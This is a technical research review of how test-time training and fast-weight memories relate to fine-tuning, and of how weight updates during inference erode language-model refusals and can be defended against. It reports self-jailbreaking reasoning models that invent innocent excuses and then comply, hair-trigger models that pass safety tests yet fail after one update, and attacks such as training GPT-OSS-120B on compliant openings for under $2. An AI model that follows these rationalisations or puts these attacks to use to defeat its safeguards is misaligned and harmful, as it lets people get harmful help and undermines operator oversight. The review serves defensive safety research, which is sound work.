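Removing LaCT's extra components one by one until only standard linear attention remained left perplexity at 16.80, only 0.37 worse than the full design. The best version, at 15.93, updated only the memory's final matrix. Most of the extra components therefore contributed little, although removing the Muon-style step that evens out the gradients raised perplexity from 15.97 to 16.80.

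### What the experiments leave open

The gradient-ascent result is not very surprising. LaCT's loss is −v · f(k), which is lower when the memory's output f(k) points towards v. With a plain matrix memory, descent adds a multiple of vkᵀ and ascent subtracts it. A memory trained by ascent therefore still stores the pair, but with the value's sign reversed, and the rest of the network can learn to reverse it back. Liu and colleagues give much the same explanation.

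The sign of the update matters a great deal with the squared-error loss that the original TTT layers use. Reversing a delta-rule step with strength b makes the memory return (1 + b) times the old value minus b times the new one, so old errors grow each time a key recurs. Liu and colleagues' experiments covered LaCT and an image classifier with the same kind of loss, so they don't show that ascent would work with squared error.

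The other two results also have less dramatic explanations. The model was trained with a fixed number of inner steps, so changing that number later would probably harm it whether or not the layer is a memory. Without queries, a token's key can still retrieve what the layer stored under similar keys earlier in the text. Tandon and colleagues found the same insensitivity when they used keys in place of queries and read the memory before updating it. Their model's loss went from 2.818 to 2.819, a difference they consider insignificant.

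*DeltaTTT* (Li, Han and colleagues, October 2026) reported results that partly support each view. It compared normal LaCT updates with a version that computes every gradient at the starting weights and so ignores what the memory has already stored. The simpler version found 37.9% of hidden items on average, against 28.3% for the normal one. This fits Liu and colleagues' view, because updates that take no account of each other are closer to plain linear attention.

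But Li and colleagues attribute the problem to poor training of the memory. When they fitted memories to a fixed set of keys and values, a plain matrix could fit better than a two-layer network after one pass, and the network needed several passes to overtake it. They then gave each layer of the network its own delta rule, which is easier to train in a single pass. Retrieval rose to 50.5%, compared with 72.4% for full attention. A better way of storing pairs did help once the model had trained with it, as one would expect of a memory. These models had only about 500 million parameters, so the question remains open for larger ones.

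### Why an equivalence is not a safety argument

The theorem applies only when the final layer is linear and has no added bias. Sun and colleagues' original TTT layers normalise the memory's output, so the theorem does not quite cover them. If the earlier layers of the memory also change, φ is different at every step, and the result is linear attention only in a loose sense. Liu and colleagues also exclude end-to-end methods such as TTT-E2E.

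A more basic difficulty is that much the same algebra applies to ordinary training. A plain gradient step on any weight matrix adds an outer product gzᵀ for each training example, where z is the input to that matrix and g is the error signal. After a fine-tuning run, the layer therefore computes

W₀x + Σ gᵢ(zᵢ · x)

which looks like linear attention over the training data. By this standard, fine-tuning a model on thousands of harmful answers is also a form of attention. The formula is correct, but it says nothing about what the error signals have taught the model.

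The theorem also doesn't show what W₀ contained before the update. In-Place TTT fits the theorem's form closely, because the matrix it changes has no bias and each write is a plain outer product. But this matrix belongs to the pretrained model, and Feng and colleagues chose it partly because researchers already regard MLP layers as a store of general knowledge. A write to it can therefore interfere with what the model learned in training, even if the write has the form of linear attention.

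### Criteria that matter for safety

Whether an update counts as training matters less than how it could change a model that has already been tested. Five practical questions, separate from any legal definition of a modification, help to assess that change.

The effect of an update during inference depends on which weights change. A fast-weight matrix holds only a summary of the current text, so overwriting it can't erase anything the model learned in training. Pretrained layers hold knowledge and contribute to refusals, so updating them can impair both. An adapter leaves the stored weights alone but changes what those layers compute, so it can have the same effect.

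If the developer trained the model with the update rule, the model has had a chance to adapt to its own updates, and ordinary tests of the released system will exercise them. This protection is only partial, because an outer loop that rewards next-token prediction does not train the model to preserve refusals unless refusal training also takes place with the updates switched on.

A change that ends with the request can harm only that request, but one that lasts longer can affect people who had no part in causing it.

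Methods that update weights during inference differ in who chooses the data. A memory layer takes in everything in its context, including text a stranger put on a web page. Per-request fine-tuning usually includes a selection step where the operator can screen the data, although the user may supply the examples. In Wu and colleagues' Select-TTT, the wording of a question also determines which passages change the weights most.

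**Can the operator undo or replay the change?** Undoing it protects later users, while replaying it lets an investigator find out what went wrong. The operator can rebuild an attention cache by running the same text through the same model. TTT-E2E also trains on its own answers, so the operator must keep those too. For test-time reinforcement learning, the operator must keep the randomly sampled answers or a way to regenerate them.

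The table applies these questions to the main mechanisms, assuming that operators reset them as their designers intend.

| Mechanism | What changes | Rule trained in advance? | How long it lasts | Who chooses the data | Undo and replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention cache | Stored activations, no weights | Yes | While the context is in use | Anyone whose text enters the context | Delete the cache; rerun the text |
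| Fast-weight matrix | A separate memory matrix | Yes | Until the memory resets | Anyone whose text enters the context | Clear the matrix; rerun the text |
| TTT layer | A small separate memory network | Yes | Until the memory resets | Anyone whose text enters the context | Restore its starting weights; rerun the text with the same chunks |
| In-place update | Some of the model's main MLP weights | Yes in TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT; no in dynamic evaluation | One document or answer | Anyone whose text enters the context, and sometimes the model itself | Restore a saved copy; rerun all text since the reset, sometimes including answers |
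| Per-request LoRA | An added adapter that alters pretrained layers | Usually no | One request | The operator's software, often using the user's examples | Delete the adapter; repeat the run with the same data, settings and random choices |
| Persistent update | An adapter, a memory or pretrained weights | Depends on the method | Until the operator replaces it | Possibly many users over time | Reload the old checkpoint and lose later learning; replay needs the full history in order |

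Fast-weight matrices and TTT layers are close to an attention cache on every criterion, so it is reasonable to treat them as inference. Testers still need to try long and hostile texts, as they would with any model. Persistent updates to pretrained weights are effectively fine-tuning, even if each change is tiny.

Per-request LoRA is a short-lived form of fine-tuning. The operator can delete the adapter instantly, which protects the next user, but the training may already have weakened the model's refusals for the current user. Tests of the released checkpoint don't cover this, because each request can produce a different adapter.

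In-place updates are the hardest to classify. In-Place TTT resembles a cache in its update rule and in how long its updates last, but it changes the same kind of weights as fine-tuning. When testing refusals, it is safer to treat it as fine-tuning until someone has measured the effect. When investigating an incident, it is closer to inference, because a complete record of the text since the last reset should be enough to reproduce the weights.

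The classification also depends on how an operator runs the system. A company could save a TTT layer's memory after each conversation and load it for the next customer. The equations would be the same, but one customer's text could then affect another's answers, and an investigator might need months of conversations to reconstruct the weights behind a single reply.

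## How weight updates affect refusals

Even a small weight update can change whether a model refuses, because refusal training acts largely on the first few words of a reply.

### Refusals depend on the opening words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with base versions that had no refusal training. Given 330 harmful instructions, the Llama chat model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

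These openings largely determine the rest of the reply. The base Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the prompts. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, although no weights had changed. For the base Gemma model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, apologies are rarely followed by instructions, and the base models had already learned this. Refusal training can therefore make a model look safe just by making the apology more likely.

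To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and compared the predictions of the base and chat models at each token. The two differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that. If h is a harmful answer to a request x, and h₁ is its first token, then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can push the left side close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. Suppose the factors are 0.5 and 0.2, and training cuts the first to 0.001. The harmful answer becomes 500 times less likely, but the model is as able as before to write the rest of it. A later update can then return the answer to its original probability by restoring only the first factor.

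The usual training methods do little to prevent this. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model learns from scores on its own samples, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, those samples contain hardly any harmful continuations to penalise.

Later fine-tuning also changes the opening of a response most. A chat model gives the first words of a compliant answer to a harmful request a very low probability, so training on such an answer produces a high loss and a large gradient at those tokens. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on harmful examples, its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps and 87.9% after six. Standard fine-tuning ended with an ASR of 88.9%, but a modified loss that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original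 model's held it to 4.6%, which is good evidence that the model was most vulnerable at the opening tokens.

Qi and colleagues also made refusals less shallow by training the model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. When a reply already contained 20 harmful tokens, the original chat model went on to give a harmful answer 56.1% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the retrained model. Later fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the retrained model's refusals less than the original's, though fine-tuning on harmful data still weakened them.

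More recent training methods have only partly solved the problem. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a standard method still had a much weaker effect after the opening of a response. Training in stages suppressed unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusals to three newer open models. No method spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and leaving the behaviour easy to correct.

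### How small changes add up

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives a convenient measure of how close a model is to complying. It adds up the probabilities of the tokens that usually begin a refusal, calls the total p, and takes the log-odds:

m = ln(p / (1 − p))

This number, called the refusal margin here, is zero when a refusal and any other opening are equally likely, and negative when a refusal is less likely. A small gradient step on a loss L, with learning rate η, changes it by approximately

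Δm ≈ −η ∇m · ∇L

The step weakens the refusal if the dot product of the two gradients is positive and strengthens it if the dot product is negative. The dot product can be positive even when the training text mentions nothing harmful.

The numbers in the next table are invented. The margin for a harmful request starts at 2, and each write to the weights lowers it by 0.4.

| Writes so far | Refusal margin | Probability of a refusal opening |
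|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | −0.4 | 40% |

If the software always picks the likelier kind of opening, the model still refuses after four writes but complies after six. A tester who looked only at the answers would have no warning of the change. If the software samples at random, refusals become less frequent with each write. Six writes of the opposite sign would raise the margin to 4.4 and the probability of a refusal to about 99%.

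Forgetting would also limit the loss of margin. If a decay gate halved the accumulated change before each new write, the total loss would approach 0.8 and the margin would never fall below 1.2. Real writes differ in size and direction, and every request has its own margin, so the average margin can be high even when one more write would make the model comply with some requests.

The starting margin also doesn't show how much each write will reduce it, because two networks can give identical outputs and still respond very differently to the same training. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so one gradient step might subtract 0.01 × w₂ from w₁ and 0.01 × w₁ from w₂. The product then falls from 1 to about 0.98 for the first pair and to 0 for the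 second.

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that no test of a model's outputs alone can guarantee that the model will stay safe after an update. They also built language models that passed standard safety tests and then answered harmful requests after a single gradient step on harmless data. They had trained the models to fail in this way, so the experiment shows that such models can exist but isn't evidence that ordinary training produces them.

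### Training on harmless data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) provides early evidence that training on harmless data can weaken refusals. It reports fine-tuning two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions and answers. One pass through Alpaca raised the share of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. With Dolly, the share rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Adding 250 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

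The size of the effect depends on both the data and the model. In Qi and colleagues' later experiments, the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries, to 15.4% after training on database queries, and to 3.3% after training on school mathematics. The rate against Gemma started at 1.8% and never exceeded 2.9% after the same training.

Newer models can lose far more than these old ones. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, ICLR 2026) studied nine open reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers had made them by training existing models on mathematics, science or code. On 313 harmful requests, the original models had ASRs below 5%, while the reasoning models had ASRs between 60% and 95%. Developers had trained one family, s1.1, on only about 1,000 examples. The threshold for a harmful answer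 was a fairly low 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, so some of these answers may have been only mildly harmful.

The reasoning models could still tell that the requests were harmful. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models to classify the requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. But in their chains of thought, the models often invented an innocent reason for a request, such as that the user might be testing a shop's security, and then complied. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. They found it in roughly 20% to 60% of the cases where the models complied, so it explains only part of the change.

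They also tested whether these sentences cause compliance or just accompany it. In 102 cases, they had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer made an excuse, and measured the activations before and after. The original sentences raised a measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered a measure of perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the rewritten ones changed each by 0.2 or less. Refusal in a reasoning model can therefore fail well after the opening tokens, so keeping those tokens fixed would probably not be enough to preserve it.

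As a remedy, adding just 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data of the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model raised its refusal rate above 95% on safety benchmarks, with no loss of performance in mathematics or science. About 37% of its safe answers still contained an excuse in the chain of thought, but the model refused.

The training method may matter as much as the data. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates written solutions, with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Across five sets of harmful prompts, supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by about 3.

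Their theory offers a reason. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the ideal result multiplies the probability of each line of reasoning r by a factor that depends on its chance of success:

P_new(r) ∝ P_old(r) × e^(g(r)/β)

g(r) is the chance that a line of reasoning r leads to a correct answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. If successful lines of reasoning are neither safer nor less safe than the others, this reweighting leaves the overall rate of safe answers unchanged. Imitation doesn't guarantee this, because it pulls the model towards text that someone else wrote.

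Both groups found that imitation training weakened refusals in the 32-billion-parameter version of s1.1, whose harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 50.3% on Cho and Song's largest set. They disagree about reinforcement learning, since Yong and Bach also found self-jailbreaking in two models trained only that way. The studies used different prompts and judges, and some of Cho and Song's starting models had little refusal behaviour to lose, including one that already gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the largest set. It would be premature to conclude that reinforcement learning on harmless tasks is safe in general.

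### Majority votes on mixed requests

All of that training took place before release. Khattar and colleagues studied refusals during test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on whichever answer most of its samples agree on. They ran TTRL on AMC competition mathematics problems, using five chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and no penalty for moving away from the starting weights. They repeated the runs with harmful requests mixed in with the problems, and again with 50 ordinary instructions mixed in instead. A separate model judged whether answers to held-out harmful prompts were harmful.

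The first table gives the ASR, before and after, on prompts from a public collection called JailbreakV-28k.

| ASR before → after TTRL (%) | Mathematics only | With harmful requests | With ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27 → 24 | 27 → 5 | 27 → 38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 → 21 | 22 → 10 | 22 → 25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 → 7 | 9 → 2 | 9 → 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 → 4 | 5 → 1 | 4 → 20 |
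| Llama-3-8B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 |

Khattar and colleagues also ran the first two conditions on two other collections, WildJailbreak and Llama Artifacts. WildJailbreak is the more varied of the two, and Llama Artifacts contains prompts that its creators had tuned against Llama-3-8B.

| ASR before → after TTRL (%) | WildJailbreak, mathematics only | WildJailbreak, with harmful requests | Llama Artifacts, mathematics only | Llama Artifacts, with harmful requests |
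|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40 → 34 | 41 → 3 | 70 → 67 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36 → 38 | 36 → 2 | 76 → 77 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20 → 19 | 6 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35 → 5 | 35 → 16 | 4 → 6 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4 → 4 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 92 | 90 → 88 |

Training on mathematics alone changed the ASR by six percentage points or less in 14 of 15 comparisons. Adding harmful requests to the training data usually strengthened refusals, lowering the ASR in 13 of 15 cases. The clear exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B on Llama Artifacts, where the ASR rose from 82% to 94%.

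Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Before any training, Llama-3.2-1B's ASR on Llama Artifacts was 0% in one set of runs and 18% in the other. For Llama-3.2-3B on WildJailbreak, training on mathematics alone lowered the ASR more than training on the mixture did, so the drop can't be attributed to the harmful requests.

Khattar and colleagues' explanation is that a majority vote reinforces the model's existing tendency to refuse or comply. But Qwen2.5-0.5B complied with 74% of the Llama Artifacts prompts before training and none afterwards, which doesn't fit a simple majority vote.

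The way TTRL extracts an answer explains most of this. The software takes the last token of each sample as its "final answer", which works for a number but not for a paragraph. Refusals tend to end in the same few stock phrases, while the endings of harmful answers vary widely. If five of eight samples comply but end in five different words, and the other three are refusals with the same ending, the refusal ending wins the vote and TTRL rewards the refusals. This also explains why refusals grew stronger more easily than compliance did. When the researchers gave a reward only if the winning answer was a number, harmful requests no longer strengthened refusals in the smallest model.

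The improvement in refusals is partly an accident of how the software extracts answers, so operators shouldn't rely on it. A version of TTRL that grouped answers by meaning could reward compliance much more consistently.

Ordinary instructions instead raised the ASR in all five models, by 2 to 16 points. Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for following instructions makes it more willing to follow harmful ones too, as in the earlier experiments with Alpaca. This result may be more worrying in practice, because a deployed model receives far more ordinary instructions than harmful requests.

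Both mixtures also reduced the benefit of TTRL for mathematics. The researchers ran the mixed experiments for 350 steps instead of 250, so that the models got as much practice on AMC problems as before. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 24.0% to 37.7% with mathematics alone, but reached between 32.3% and 36.0% with harmful requests added and 33.7% with ordinary instructions added. Llama-3-8B rose from 6.5% to 14.0% with mathematics alone, but fell to 0% with the Llama Artifacts requests added.

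A possible explanation is that the models had started to reuse stock phrases whatever the problem, as the training logs show. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, often wrote "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0". A model that is collapsing towards stock phrases can do well on a refusal test without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

These updates accumulated over hundreds of steps with no reset, so the update from a single request would probably have a smaller effect. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) found that updates made separately for each request loosened refusals in several small models, and loosened them far more when an attacker chose the data.

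An operator can also use updates to strengthen refusals on purpose. *Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects successful attacks while the model is in use, pairs each detected request with a refusal, and trains a LoRA adapter on the pairs. The training also includes ordinary questions and answers so that the model doesn't start refusing everything. After about ten detected attacks of one kind, the attack success rate for that kind fell to nearly zero. The method depends on keeping the updates for later requests and on detecting attacks correctly.

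### Fast-weight and TTT layers

All of these results come from ordinary models that their developers or operators fine-tuned, either fully or through adapters. No published study appears to have tested whether writes to a fast-weight or TTT layer weaken refusals. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) points out that models with TTT layers or a Titans memory learn their update rule during pretraining, unlike the models in these experiments. The results therefore may not apply to them.

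Researchers have measured refusals in models that contain fast weights. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tests how random sampling affects refusals in models including Qwen3.5-9B. That model's Gated DeltaNet layers write to memory at every token, as *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) notes, so any refusal comes after many writes. But the refusal study varied only the sampling randomness, not the memory's contents. To test the memory's effect directly, researchers could give the model a long text followed by a request, and compare refusals when the memory is left intact and when it is cleared just before the request.

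The closest evidence is about where refusals come from in models with recurrent layers. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied transformers, Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention, and two other designs. In each model they looked for a refusal direction, the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless prompts. They then took the direction from a Llama transformer, used a rotation to align the two models' activations, and removed the direction from Falcon-Mamba. This made Falcon-Mamba answer harmful requests, while removing a random direction had much less effect.

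Falcon-Mamba computes a step size for each token, which controls how much that token writes into its memory, much like the write strength in the delta rule. A probe that read only the step sizes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Recurrent layers therefore carry information relevant to refusals, and a memory full of other material could plausibly disturb it. Bosco and Srinivasan didn't test this, and Falcon-Mamba's update rule differs from the one in Qwen3.5.

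Designs that update a model's main MLP layers have more in common with the fine-tuning experiments. In TTT-E2E, each updated block also has a second MLP that stays fixed, which could help protect refusals but can't guarantee them. Both MLPs add their outputs to the same activations, so a changed MLP can cancel what the fixed one contributes. For example, if the fixed parts of a model add 1.5 to the refusal margin and the updated MLPs initially add 0.5, the model complies once updates push the MLPs' contribution below −1.5. A developer could try to concentrate refusal training in the fixed parts or do that training with the updates switched on, but neither approach has published results for TTT-E2E.

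## Fine-tuning safeguards when any request can change the weights

Companies that sell fine-tuning already let customers change a model's weights and have built safety checks around the process. Most of these checks run before or after a training job whose result the customer will use many times, so they are a poor fit for an update that exists only for one request.

### How providers guard fine-tuning today

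Microsoft checks both the training data and the tuned model, according to its 2025 guide *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o and GPT-4. Software first searches the data for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content, and the fine-tuning job fails if there is too much. After training, the software simulates conversations with the tuned model, and Microsoft won't deploy a model that produces harmful content above a set rate. Customers can't change these thresholds.

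OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a similar test of the finished model. The test covers 13 categories of harm, each with its own pass mark, and OpenAI blocks any model that falls below one of them. The guide doesn't mention screening the training data, but developers in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, report that the company rejects some files as unsafe without explaining why. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to *Deprecations*, it stopped accepting new organisations on May 7, 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

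Providers can also limit what customers control. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists three training settings: the number of passes through the data, the adapter size and a learning-rate multiplier. Tinker, the service that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used for TTT-Discover, gives customers far more freedom. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that they bring their own data, loss functions and training loops. The company accepts that this allows more misuse than ordinary access to a model. It considers this less risky than releasing the weights, because it can monitor customers, keep guardrails in place and withdraw access.

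Monitoring continues once the tuned model is in use. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says Amazon may run classifiers on model inputs and outputs, including those of customers' fine-tuned models, and may suspend customers who break its rules. AWS has since said it may also store or review inputs and outputs in limited circumstances.

These checks can miss harmful fine-tuning even when the fine-tuning is of the ordinary kind. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) points out that a harmful dataset can look innocuous, and that a tuned model can pass its tests and misbehave only when its input contains a trigger known to the attacker.

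### What is left of these checks for a single request

| Check | What it presumes | What remains when an update lasts one request |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the data | A complete dataset before training starts | Screening of text that users supply or software retrieves, but not of text the model has yet to write |
| Limiting training options | A provider that controls the training code | Nearly all of it, if the operator sets the update rule |
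| Testing the tuned model | A job with an end, and a checkpoint that will serve many requests | A very short test at most |
| Monitoring use | Records of what each customer does over time | Most of it, but the weights behind a suspicious answer are gone unless the operator saved or can rebuild them |

Screening works best when the training data is a file that the provider can check before training. It works less well for reinforcement learning, as in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, where a customer supplies questions and a program that scores the answers, and the model writes the answers during training. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) has the same problem and has no scoring program to inspect, because it treats the most common answer among the model's samples as correct. Screening for harmful content also misses data that has no harmful content but can still weaken refusals.

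Testing the updated model takes too much compute to repeat for every request. Suppose a provider tries 50 prompts in each of 13 categories and the model writes 200 tokens in reply to each. That is 130,000 tokens of testing, 260 times as much as a 500-token answer. A provider can justify this for a model that will answer a million requests, but not for one that will be discarded after a single answer.

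Limits on training options are the easiest safeguard to carry over, since an operator that offers test-time training as a feature can fix the learning rate, the number of steps and the layers that change. Choosing the limits is harder, because one that is safe for one model could be far too high for another. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* reports attacks on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B through Tinker. The attackers trained the model on five harmful requests, each paired with the opening of a compliant answer. The attack failed with fewer than five gradient steps. After ten steps, the model gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to every test prompt, and the attack cost less than $2. A limit of four steps would have stopped this attack, but a single step of full fine-tuning raised the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, from 8% to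 96%.

### Protecting refusals during an update

Other defences change the update itself. Researchers designed most of them for fine-tuning jobs, and no published study appears to have tested them on updates that last for a single request.

Qi and colleagues' modified loss protects the first five tokens of an answer. It looks well suited to stopping the Tinker attack, which trained the model on compliant openings 10 to 20 tokens long, but it would work only where the operator chooses the loss, and Tinker's customers write their own. It also doesn't apply when a model trains on its prompt, because a contract or a book chapter isn't a reply and has no opening that could be a refusal.

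*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* cites work by Kazdan and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, on fine-tuning attacks that bypass this kind of token-level protection. An attacker can train a model to open with a refusal and then comply, which leaves the protected tokens largely unchanged.

A different defence removes the dangerous part of an update before applying it. Let s be the direction in which a change to the weights raises the refusal margin fastest, scaled to length 1. The software replaces the update ΔW with

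ΔW − (ΔW · s)s

Removing the update's component along s leaves the margin almost unchanged if the update is small. If s is (0.6, 0.8) and the update is (1, −2), their dot product is −1, so the update would weaken refusals. The corrected update is (1.6, −1.2), whose dot product with s is zero. But each harmful request has its own s, and every direction the software removes leaves less room for what the update was meant to store.

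Safe LoRA, a method from 2024, estimates the relevant directions without any test requests. It subtracts a base model's weights from those of its chat version to get V, the combined effect of refusal training and all other chat training. It then compares an adapter's change, BA, with CBA, where

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Multiplying by C gives more weight to the directions that chat training changed most. In layers where BA and CBA point in clearly different directions, Safe LoRA replaces BA with CBA. The matrix C is the same for every request, so the correction takes little enough compute to apply to every adapter. It can't help with a fast-weight matrix that starts at zero, because the base and chat versions of that matrix are identical, which makes V zero. With In-Place TTT, V exists, but multiplying a write by C would also distort the values it is meant to store.

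The simplest defence is to mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data. In the experiments described earlier, this helped GPT-3.5 Turbo only a little but restored refusals in one of Yong and Bach's reasoning models. In per-request fine-tuning, adding 50 safety examples would make a run on five examples 11 times as long, but a run on 250 practice puzzles only a fifth longer.

Since every request starts from the same weights, an operator might hope to compute the gradient of the safety examples once and reuse it. This would achieve very little. If p is the probability of a refusal opening and m is the refusal margin, the gradient of the usual loss is

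∇(−ln p) = −(1 − p)∇m

At p = 0.99, the correction is only 1% as strong as it is near p = 0. The safety examples start to counteract the update only after it has done some damage, so the software has to recompute their gradient at each step. In a method that takes a single step, mixing in safety examples would do almost nothing for a model that already refuses reliably.

### Preparing a model for later updates

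Training for tamper resistance happens before release. The developer simulates harmful updates and adjusts the starting weights W₀ so that the model still refuses afterwards. In simplified form, the training minimises

L(W₀) + c · R(W₀ + ΔW)

where L is the ordinary loss, R is the loss on refusals after a simulated update ΔW, and c sets how much refusals count. TTT-E2E's outer loop has the same structure, except that it rewards good predictions after the updates instead of refusals.

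Users can train open-weight models however they like, and researchers are still looking for safeguards that last through such training. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) asks for work on safeguards that survive both deliberate attacks and ordinary further training, and suggests testing them against attack methods that the developer didn't train on. The company doesn't rely on refusals in its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, and based its decision to release the weights partly on what those versions could do.

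Safeguards should be easier to protect against test-time updates than against fine-tuning of a downloaded model. Someone who downloads a model can choose the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of steps, while someone who sends a prompt to TTT-E2E can choose only the text. The developer can therefore simulate the exact update rule the model will use. TTT-E2E already computes gradients through its updates, so adding a refusal loss to its outer loop is a natural next experiment.

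### Limiting what an update can write

Most test-time methods already restrict their updates, but for reasons other than safety. Tandon and colleagues update only the last quarter of TTT-E2E's blocks as a compromise between storage and computation, and note that longer contexts might need a different choice. If a developer relied on this limit for safety, it could conflict with later improvements to the model's memory.

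Changed layers can also cancel what frozen ones, such as TTT-E2E's fixed MLPs, contribute to a refusal. A cap on the size of the update addresses this more directly. For small updates, the change in the refusal margin can't exceed

‖∇m‖ × ‖ΔW‖

For illustration, suppose ∇m has length 4 and the operator caps each update at length 0.1. One update can lower the margin by at most 0.4, but TTT-E2E makes 128 updates while reading a 128K-token prompt, and together they could lower the margin by up to about 51. To be useful for safety, the cap has to apply to the total distance from the released weights.

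In-Place TTT and TTT-NTP already cap the size of their updates, but neither paper measures how its cap affects refusals. To set a cap for safety, an operator would first need to estimate ‖∇m‖ across many harmful requests, especially its largest values. Bakman and colleagues' models passed standard safety tests and then failed after one gradient step, which shows that these values can be very large without affecting a model's answers before the update. A tight cap also limits how much the model can learn from the text.

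### What a reset prevents and what it leaves open

Resetting the weights to a stored checkpoint stops one user's update from affecting the next user and stops small changes from building up over weeks. The operator can verify the reset easily, and with little compute, by comparing the restored weights with the checkpoint. Any operator that doesn't need persistent learning has good reason to use resets.

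Resetting the weights after each answer does not protect the current answer. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* uses this kind of reset, and its attacks still work because the model has already produced the harmful text. A model acting as an agent may also have sent an email or run a program before the reset.

If the weights are reset after each request, more can go wrong before the reset when the request is long. A short question may involve one update or none, but if an agent's whole task counts as one request, the agent could work for hours and process millions of tokens, with an update every thousand tokens. An operator can reset the weights more often, but the model then loses what it has learned about the task.

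Resetting the weights also doesn't clear the conversation. If a harmful answer stays in the chat history, a model that trains on its context will train on that answer again at the next message. The operator would have to remove the answer from the history as well as from the weights.

Finally, a reset means that every attempt starts from the same weights, so an attacker can try many training sets until one works. Failed attempts leave no trace in the model, so only account-level monitoring would reveal the repeated attempts.

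### Comparing the model before and after an update

*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* also proposes a detector that measures the model's perplexity on a private set of openings from compliant replies to harmful requests. It compares the perplexity before and after an update and raises an alarm if it falls too far. On four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using per-request LoRA adapters, the detector caught every harmful update and raised false alarms on at most 2% of harmless ones. The researchers did not test it against attackers who know how it works.

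The final evaluation used only about 50 harmless updates per model, so a 2% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. Some of the updates counted as harmless used Alpaca data, which can weaken refusals over a longer run. The detector is therefore better at showing that somebody trained the model on harmful answers than at showing that the updated model is safe.

The alarm requires a moderate amount of computation. The researchers used 100 harmful and 100 harmless items with answers of 10 to 20 tokens. If an item averages 75 tokens including the question, one pass over the set is 15,000 tokens. The operator can store the results for the released weights, so each check needs only one pass through the updated model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that pass takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, or roughly one and a half seconds on an A100 chip running at half its peak speed. The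 alarm depends only on the harmful items, so leaving out the harmless ones would reduce the computation by at least half.

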